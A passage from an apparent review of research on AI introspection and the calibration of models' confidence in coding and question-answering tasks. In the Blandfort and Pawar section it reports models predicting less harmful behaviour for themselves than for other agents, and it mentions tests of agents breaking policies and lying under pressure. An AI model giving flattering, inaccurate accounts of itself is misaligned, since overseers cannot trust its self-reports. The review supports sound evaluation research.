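Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a causal link between an internal state and a report is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and correctly reports a fever, her state helped cause her report, but she has not introspected. Under their stricter definition, introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone can prompt a model for a sentence and guess its sampling temperature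 from the text, or draw several answers and compare them, so neither method qualifies. A model that could read its sampling temperature from its own internal activity would qualify if an outsider needed more computation to do so as reliably.

They also repeated the temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, the models judged the temperature of sentences that they or other models had written at clearly high or low settings. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and a model judging its own temperature did no better than a different model judging it from the same text.

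These results count against the temperature example more than against the light definition, which already requires accuracy. The thermometer case is a stronger objection to that definition. Oddly, though, the stricter definition makes introspection depend on how much compute other people's tools need. If researchers invented a way to read a model's temperature from its activity using very little compute, a model that had been introspecting would stop doing so without having changed. Song and colleagues accept that their stricter definition doesn't fit every intuition, since they designed it to pick out the kind of access that would be useful in practice. If a model rereads its patch and lowers its estimate, a second model reviewing the patch could have told the developer the same thing.

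Aoki and colleagues define strict privileged access without considering how much computation it takes. A model has this access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because it is present in the model's internal states, while an observer who knows only the input and output text can't. They tested whether models could use such access to control their own activity. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, which the researchers computed from its internal activity using a rule they kept secret. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any effects were small and inconsistent. But controlling a state is harder than reporting it, so a model might fail this test and still be able to report how sure it is.

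### Whether there is anyone to introspect

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that even a reliable link between an internal state and a report would not amount to introspection. One reason she gives is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists throughout. A model processes each turn of a conversation as a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only a transcript that it rereads connects one turn to the next. Even the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose theory of personal identity does not posit a separate self, required the right kind of causal connections between earlier and later mental states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Following Jonathan Birch, Zakharova denies that rereading a transcript is enough. She compares the apparent speaker to a fictional character with a diary, who does not exist and so cannot introspect, however detailed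 the diary is.

This argument is weaker against confidence reports than against claims about a lasting inner life. A model can give an answer and its confidence in that answer in a single turn, and Zakharova acknowledges the objection that a subject lasting only a moment might still introspect. A claim such as "I can fix bugs of this kind" covers many conversations, but its truth depends largely on the model's weights, which persist between conversations.

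Zakharova next argues that introspection seems to rule out mistaking someone else's state for one's own, while the temperature report does not. According to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, someone who feels hungry in the usual way can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" The temperature report leaves the equivalent question open, because the sentence the model examined could have come from another model. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads her own paragraph about elephants, finds it muddled, and infers that she was anxious when she wrote it, just as she would infer about a stranger from the stranger's paragraph.

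The argument applies to confidence. If "90%" expresses only a judgement that the bug is easy, one can still ask whether this model would fix it, even if someone probably would. But whether a report has this fault depends on its source. A signal that arises from a model's own attempt to recall a fact belongs only to that model, so a report based on it would not need a further step to identify whose chances it describes.

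Zakharova's remaining argument is against François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's definition, on which a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way it can use to control its behaviour. A smart heating system monitors the temperature in each room, adjusts itself and sends readings to its owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that its states are not mental, but Zakharova points out that the monitoring could work exactly the same way if they were. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "introspection", but not to distrust the readings.

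Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, take the opposite side. They reject five objections to machine introspection:

- Training data contains no direct route to self-knowledge.
- A model's knowledge is static, while mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning distorts self-reports.
- Models themselves deny having inner experience.
- Models only mimic language and don't understand it.

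Some of these are weak. A model's denial of inner experience, for example, carries little weight if its self-reports are unreliable. Cappelen and Dever even suggest that models might introspect better than people, because their processing power and skill with patterns could give them more sophisticated theories of mind. But a better theory of mind would help a model understand every mind, and an outsider with the same theory would understand the model equally well. A model that applied such a theory to itself would be introspecting only if human introspection is itself a theory of mind that people apply to themselves. Some philosophers and psychologists think it is, and Comșa and Shanahan modelled their definition on such accounts.

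### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests experimentally whether models have privileged access to themselves. Under its definition, a model M1's correct report of a fact about itself is introspective if a stronger model, M2, does not report that fact when given M1's training data and the same question. One example is the claim "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". The claim could be introspective if M1's training included no corrections of its multiplication, but if it included many, another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

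Researchers asked models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the reply would favour the wealth-seeking option, without writing out any working. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour on similar questions, its accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained other models to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed accordingly. But the models struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and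 the training did not help them with related tasks.

This is the best-known positive result, and researchers disagree about what it means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. But it denies that the experiments show any explicit awareness of how the model processes information. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may simulate its reply internally and then read off the feature it was asked about, much as a person asked for the second letter of the capital of France thinks of "Paris" and then picks out the "a".

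If that is the mechanism, it doesn't help much with confidence, because a model that has its answer in view can tell what the answer's second letter is but not whether the answer is right. Training also seems to matter. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for introspection that had emerged on its own in 21 open models and did not find it (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*).

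### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested confidence directly. They define individuated metacognition as a model's capacity to assess its own abilities question by question, without exercising them, in a way that is specific to that model and goes beyond any signal it shares with others. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question before attempting it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

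Their analysis assumes that each model has a hidden degree of confidence and says yes when it passes some threshold. On a set of factual questions, a single factor common to all the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in this hidden confidence. The models were like examiners who rank the scripts in much the same order but set different pass marks. The common ranking was only a rough guide to success. Its correlation with the main factor in the models' actual performance was 0.59 over all the factual questions, but 0.23 on the ones that divided the models. (On mathematics and programming, the data broke the assumptions of the method, so Moran and Whiting treat that part of the analysis as exploratory.)

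They then compared the models in pairs. For models A and B and question i, let c be 1 if a model says it can answer and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if it does answer correctly and 0 if not. The differences are

Δc_i = c_A,i − c_B,i and Δy_i = y_A,i − y_B,i.

If models know their own strengths, the two differences should go together, so when A says yes and B says no, A should be more likely to succeed. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and found an average of 0.037 on the factual questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge, because a stronger model that says yes more often will tend to succeed where a weaker model has said no. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect vanished.

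It survived on one mathematics benchmark, where the average τ was 0.072, but almost all of it came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it. When both models in a pair could do that, their difference in confidence was not significantly informative. Moran and Whiting set these cases aside because they were looking for self-assessment without an attempt. Attempting a task is still a good way to find out whether one can do it, but it isn't inside access, because a developer who can run the model can run the same trial.

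For each benchmark, they also asked a representative model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this confidence with the average verdict of all the models. The figures below are AUROC values for predicting whether the representative model was right.

| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
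| Facts | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

An average over many judges usually beats a single judge because individual errors cancel out, so the table doesn't prove that the models lack private information. The pairwise results are better evidence that they do. The models' verdicts also leave out some of the relevant information in their output. A simple classifier using the question and surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe", predicted success better than the model's own verdicts did on three of the six benchmarks.

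The general level of confidence did vary from model to model, and a model that said yes readily on one benchmark tended to do so on others. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models judging the age of writers, found the same with numerical confidence. The confidence figure predicted which model had produced it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4 stayed close to 88 out of 100 throughout. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right (r = 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. A model's confidence can thus be distinctive without reflecting any knowledge the model has of itself.

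### How much there is for a model to know about itself

If all models succeeded and failed at the same things, even perfect self-knowledge would add nothing to a good theory of models in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, therefore measured how far models differ before testing whether they know about these differences. They ran twelve model configurations from six labs through nine evaluations of capability and of traits such as demographic bias, giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. Each evaluation had many conditions, such as different academic subjects, and they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition.

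Let r_pool be the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

1 − (r_pool / c)².

If the correlation is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.85, for example, about 5% of the variation is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this share at about 4% for capability and as much as 97% for tests of whether agents break the policies they work under. Failing to find self-knowledge about capability is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because so little of the variation in capability is specific to the model.

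That 4% concerns which conditions are hard, not which individual questions a model will miss. Two models may both do worse in law than in biology and still miss different questions in each field. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that only one of two similar-sized models was right on about 20% of factual questions and 25% of mathematical ones. Some of these differences are due to chance, but they leave more room for self-knowledge about a single answer than about a whole field.

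Blandfort and Pawar showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own rates. They asked the same about "capable AI agents in general", and also used the average of what the other models predicted about themselves. These are the correlations with the model's actual behaviour:

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
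| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The other models again had the benefit of averaging. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. When the models had only a description of the situation, without the test questions, their predictions about themselves barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). The largest models did no better at this than the smaller ones.

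The policy tests are the most informative, because there was so much for a model to know about itself. On the two sets, self-predictions scored 0.11 and 0.22, better than the same models' predictions about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did better on the first set (0.24) and about as well on the second (0.21). The models saw only how each interaction began, so the low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to forecast a long exchange.

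Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description, a model's estimate of its own harmful behaviour was on average 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its estimate for AI agents in general. Naming the model also raised predictions of capability, where a high rate is flattering. Models had no advantage in predicting themselves even when given a record of their own past behaviour. They predicted themselves with a correlation of 0.19, while another language model with the same record reached 0.28.

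Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile these results with those of Binder and colleagues. When a model produces a reply, the computation contains features of that reply, so training can connect a report to them. A success rate across many situations is a tendency of the weights, and no single run of the network represents it. Training a model on its own record can teach it the rate as a fact, but the training also changes its behaviour, so its report partly describes the model as it was before that training. If this is right, confidence in a particular answer is more likely to rest on inside access than a claim such as "I can fix bugs of this kind".

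### Signals that belong to one model

Ashuach and colleagues found some information about a model's abilities in its own internal activity that they could not get from another model's. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity as it read the question or another model's. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Over all the questions, the other model's activity was generally about as informative as the model's own. They suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference, since signs that one model will succeed are also signs that the other will, so they looked at the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On those questions, the model's own activity predicted its success better in all the factual sets, by about 5%, but had no advantage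 in mathematics.

This makes sense if the private signal comes from memory. Whether a model has stored an obscure fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem is largely visible in the problem. The advantage also grew in the later layers of the network, which is consistent with it building up while the model retrieves the fact. The 5% may be an overestimate, because a classifier that reads another model's activity learns to rely on signs of that model's success, and these mislead it on questions chosen because the two models disagree. This can't fully explain the advantage, since the same handicap produced no gap in mathematics.

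A classifier can find a signal in a model that the model itself does not use. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) looked for evidence in models' behavior that they use such signals, and avoided asking them how sure they were. He borrowed the idea from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by opting out of a hard trial. In his Delegate Game, a model was given a series of difficult questions and chose whether to answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose earlier performance it had been shown. The aim was for the team to get as many right answers as possible. If the model has access to its own confidence, it should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest.

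Many models did this to some extent. After controlling for visible cues such as topic and length, Ackerman found correlations of up to 0.3 between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right in an earlier test. Using the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead of its earlier correctness raised the correlation to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than the better of its two members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. Models also followed misleading cues, and several tended to pass on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those.

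Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether models can work out how they would answer a question. The model received a question it had answered before, without its earlier answer, and a message that the answer had been wrong. To be sure of giving a different answer, it had to work out its first one. In a control condition, the message said only that the response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose changes, on both question sets he analysed in detail, he could not explain by random guessing, a preference for implausible options or added noise.

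These games show that some models act on information related to their own chances of answering correctly, but not that the information is private. Ackerman's controls included each model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, but not what other language models find hard, which is the signal Moran and Whiting found that models share. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue more generally in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection, because a model may be matching patterns in surface cues.

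### Accurate without being self-knowledge

Suppose a model bases its "90%" entirely on how hard it judges the bug to be for coding models in general. If the model is typical of them, the figure will be about right. A reliabilist can call the report justified, and a competence theorist can credit the model's skill at judging bugs. The signal model described earlier, whose figure falls to 30% when the repair needs a missing server, could work this way. Similarly, an average runner who predicts her marathon time from the average for her age will be about right, but her prediction relies more on knowledge of marathons than on knowledge of herself.

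As with confidence copied from people, the figure may match the model's own chances by luck or for a stable reason, such as the models' similar training. If the match is luck, the competence theorist should credit the model for judging the bug but not for judging its own chances.

The difference matters in practice when a developer has to choose between models. Suppose model A fixes 75% of Python bugs and 75% of database bugs, while model B fixes 95% and 55%. If each reports the average for such models, their reports will both be 85% for Python and 65% for databases. The developer can correctly learn from these reports that the database bugs are harder, but not that A is better at fixing them. Moran and Whiting point out that systems that send each question to the most confident model depend on this information about how the models differ.

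A model's report about itself can be justified without inside access. Suppose a developer keeps a log of how well different models fix different kinds of bugs. A model that could consult the log would report its own success rates correctly. Its report would be about itself and well supported, even though anyone else with the log could say the same. Similarly, a patient who knows her blood pressure from a monitor is as justified as one who could somehow feel it. These cases count against requiring inside access for justification in general.

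Inside access would not be enough either, since a private signal can be misleading. A model might rely on a signal of familiarity that no outsider could detect, and be wrong most of the time because familiar questions are often trick questions. Justification depends on how well the signal indicates success, and the signal's privacy matters only because it can add information that the question doesn't already reveal.

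The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that, for factual questions, a network contains a signal that could add to the generic estimate. On Tang's theory, high confidence is unjustified if the thinker has a further ground that supports a different level of confidence. A model that can tell it has failed to retrieve a fact is therefore unjustified in reporting that the question is easy. If the model has no way to use the signal, however, the signal is more like the acidity of a person's blood, which the person cannot sense, and the generic estimate may be the best that the model can justify.

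## How accurate models' confidence reports are

Most models that researchers have tested succeed less often than they say they will, though their figures are usually of some help in predicting which attempts will succeed. For a process reliabilist, these comparisons of stated confidence with actual success are the main evidence on whether a model's "90%" is justified. The results vary greatly with the difficulty of the tasks, when researchers ask, and how they score the replies.

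### Forecasts of success on coding tasks

The simplest experiment by Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed each task to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and asked each model for its percentage chance of solving the task in one attempt. They also warned the models that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Each model attempted the tasks in a separate run.

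Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and most Claude models were worse at these predictions than several of their rivals. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will predict its own success more accurately. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reaches a related conclusion from experiments that weakened models in different ways, such as degrading part of their memory or cutting their reasoning short. The reliability of a model's confidence depended on the source of its competence as well as on how well it performed.

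### A dollar won or lost

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor who was offered nine BigCodeBench tasks, one after another. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining cost nothing. All the model's earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

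Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so the game can't test whether a model knows its own particular strengths. Each game had nine contracts, each either solvable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and each model played every pattern once. Half of all contracts were unsolvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per game.

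Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved their profits greatly, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All of the models remained overconfident. Their average forecasts stayed above 50% even though they could complete only half of the contracts and the prompt stated that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

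The successful models became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones, so they earned more mainly by being more cautious and accepting fewer contracts.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their own forecasts. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepts contracts above it and declines those below it. A threshold of this kind accounted for nearly all the decisions. From the thresholds they worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars, a rational player whose forecast exactly equals its threshold p should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

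p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If a model's threshold is 70%, the equation implies that it weights a one-dollar loss about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as heavily as a one-dollar gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which partly made up for their inflated forecasts. For example, a model that overstates its chances by 20 points and accepts only contracts it rates at 70% or higher is accepting contracts with at least a 50% chance of success.

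Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally and did badly because their forecasts were too high. The thresholds are evidence for this, but the values derived from them add little, because any threshold between 0 and 1 implies a player who prefers more money to less. The models also wrote each forecast just before the decision, on the same line, so a model may have made its decision fit its forecast.

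### Estimates during a long repair

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models, five from OpenAI and five from the Claude family, 499 of the 500 software repairs described earlier (a technical fault excluded one). They asked for a new confidence estimate after every tool call and told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs. They expected the estimates to improve as a model learned more about the bug.

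Most models' estimates didn't improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after the attempt than at the first step for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which at first set those repairs apart, but it also rose more slowly on repairs that would fail. Discrimination recovered in several of these models when they reflected on the patch they had submitted. Models trained to reason at length before replying did no better than the others.

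Scoring estimates made partway through a task needs some care. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target for the confidence c_t that an agent reports at step t as

c_t ≈ P(the whole task succeeds | h_t),

where h_t is everything that has happened so far. Long tasks can have many good routes, so asking whether each single step was "correct" makes little sense. The paper warns that a score computed over all steps at once mixes foresight with how far along the agent is and how hard the task is. Suppose an agent's confidence drops a little at every step, whatever happens, and failed runs last longer than successful ones. Most of the low figures will then come from failures, and the agent will seem to see failure coming when it is only counting steps. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by comparing estimates made at the same step.

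### Before the attempt and after it

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewing a finished patch gives a more accurate estimate of success than forecasting before any work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs that typically involve changes to several files. One copy of a model did the repair, and another copy, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success. Depending on the condition, the second copy saw the project before the repair, the partly finished work, or the completed patch. In another condition, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

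In the table, the first number in each cell is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, and the second is the AUROC.

| Model | Actual success | Before the repair | After it | After it, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 / 0.62 | +39 / 0.58 | +26 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 / 0.53 | +55 / 0.51 | +40 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 / 0.64 | +34 / 0.55 | +20 / 0.64 |

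Gemini predicted 99% success before the repair and 77% after it, but succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. Its predictions before the repair were so high that they left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. All three models distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail slightly better before the repair than in an ordinary review after it, although they had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant with only 100 tasks, but they are all in the same direction.

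Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewer's confidence. One task required adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the patch was written, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the work depended on an option whose exact name the agent couldn't look up. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer gave an estimate of 82%, but the patch failed.

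Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them, but for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so the instruction lowered its confidence without helping it tell them apart. A simple statistical rescaling of its ordinary reviews gave much better calibration. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on bad patches, which suggests that they had found some real faults, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

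Taken at face value, the models' estimates were less accurate than repeating each model's overall success rate for every task. Repeating that rate would give a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores in the study were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The models had no record of their success rates, but a developer with a log of past repairs would, and using it would be more accurate than taking any of these estimates literally.

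The reviewing copy of Claude became less confident as it saw more of the run, whereas the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' earlier study became more confident as they worked. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The estimates fell by similar amounts on successful and failed repairs, so the drop did little to help tell them apart. The two studies may have differed because the Sonnet models were judging their own work, while the fresh copy of Claude was judging unfinished work it hadn't done itself, although the tasks and models were also different.

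### Weaker models with similar forecasts

A single attempt shows only whether a model succeeded once. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran every task 32 times, so they could compare a model's forecast with its own success rate on that same task. They tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Each model saw only the task description before making its forecast. These are the approximate average forecasts, followed by the actual success rates:

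| Model | 100 easier tasks | 89 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% |

On the easier tasks, the models' forecasts lie within ten percentage points of each other, while their success rates are spread across thirty. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% success rate. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

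Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, which raised its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 10 on the harder one. Its average forecasts nevertheless fell slightly. This resembles the imagined model that keeps writing "80%" after training has made it more accurate. Tmax-9B's forecasts became better calibrated, but mostly because its success rate rose towards them.

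GLM-5.2 was the best calibrated of the three, with a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier tasks, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the other two. It was overconfident by 13 to 15 points in a study from October 2026, much less than Kaddour and colleagues had measured in February. However, it usually completed the tasks it was given, and task difficulty has a large effect on overconfidence.

### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

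Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models, in a study whose plan they had registered in advance. The models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered six sets of questions and reported their confidence in each answer. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

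Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which little else changes. A model learns a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age, for example 25. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. For a guess g, a margin r and a person of sex s who has reached age a, it is

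P(g − r ≤ age at death ≤ g + r | reached age a, sex s).

When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they reported 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy indicator of accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy, which leaves models overconfident, and on easy questions models are underconfident. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an easier mix could have made the same models look underconfident. The explanation also makes the large gaps in the coding studies less surprising, since models failed most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

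The average hides big differences between models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence kept pace and 1 means that it ignored difficulty altogether. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 0.053. Reasoning models as a group had an average confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%, while ordinary chat models had 66.5% and 52.8%. (The researchers discarded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", which may have been among the more sensible ones.)

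Comparisons with people don't clearly show whether models are better or worse calibrated. In *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), most of 18 models scored below a group of 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. But that score combined calibration with a self-rating questionnaire and a test of listing the conditions used to solve a problem. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Trent Cash and others that compared confidence directly, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, and found that the models' confidence was generally about as accurate as people's or more accurate.

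### Whether reasoning makes confidence more accurate

The good results for reasoning models on LifeEval don't extend to every kind of question. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on two older sets of school and general-knowledge questions, where they made few mistakes, but poorly calibrated on graduate-level science and obscure facts.

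For three of the four models, calibration error and accuracy had an almost perfect negative correlation across question sets. A model that always reported 90% confidence would produce this pattern, since its calibration error would be 90% minus its accuracy whenever its accuracy was below 90%. Claude's confidence varied more. However, each of these correlations is based on only five question sets.

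Mei and colleagues then varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. On the graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On the obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose more, because the models became surer of their wrong answers. This fits the LifeEval result, since reasoning can help a model work out the chance of dying within a given span of years but can't supply a date it never learned.

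Having a new session look for flaws in a model's reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude. In one example, a model used rough biographical guesses to conclude that the artist Jasper Johns had commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, and reported 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. A new session, given this reasoning and told to find flaws in it, lowered the confidence to 20%.

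Stated confidence also leaves out information that a model's own answers contain. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 subjects. A single confidence report separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in science and engineering and 0.69 in the humanities, but only 0.57 in law. The researchers then asked each question twice and averaged the stated confidence with the share of answers that agreed. This raised the averages to 0.84 in mathematics, 0.80 in science and engineering and 0.75 in the humanities, which were higher than the scores from averaging stated confidence over eight attempts.

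### The same answers, scored differently

Some published comparisons find that a model's stated confidence is more accurate than the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer, and others find the opposite. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the choice of prompt can produce either result. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For each of the 20 combinations of model and question set, they kept the model's answers, its stated confidence and the judgements of which answers were right the same, and changed only the text that came before an answer when they computed its token probability.

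For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n, they used the geometric mean,

token confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n),

so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. When the answer followed the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.15. When the same answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability, token confidence averaged 0.73. The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence was 0.70 throughout. Stated confidence therefore looks better on average in the first setting and worse in the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the method with the lower calibration error changed as well.

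Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction and little from where the answer began. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also showed the shift. The rule for marking answers mattered in some conditions. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which makes any overconfident measure look worse.

The finding that models overstate their chances in coding tasks, where automatic tests decide what counts as success, still stands. But a figure such as "an AUROC of 0.57" depends on the prompt and the marking rule as well as the model. A developer who sets a rule like "check everything below 60%" should choose the cutoff with the prompt she will actually use.

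Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers to rate. On trivia questions whose answers had several accepted spellings, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, so their stated confidence depended partly on how familiar an answer looked. Across all questions, a correct answer got on average about 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of the pairs both got the same figure.

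### Asking about effort and ability instead

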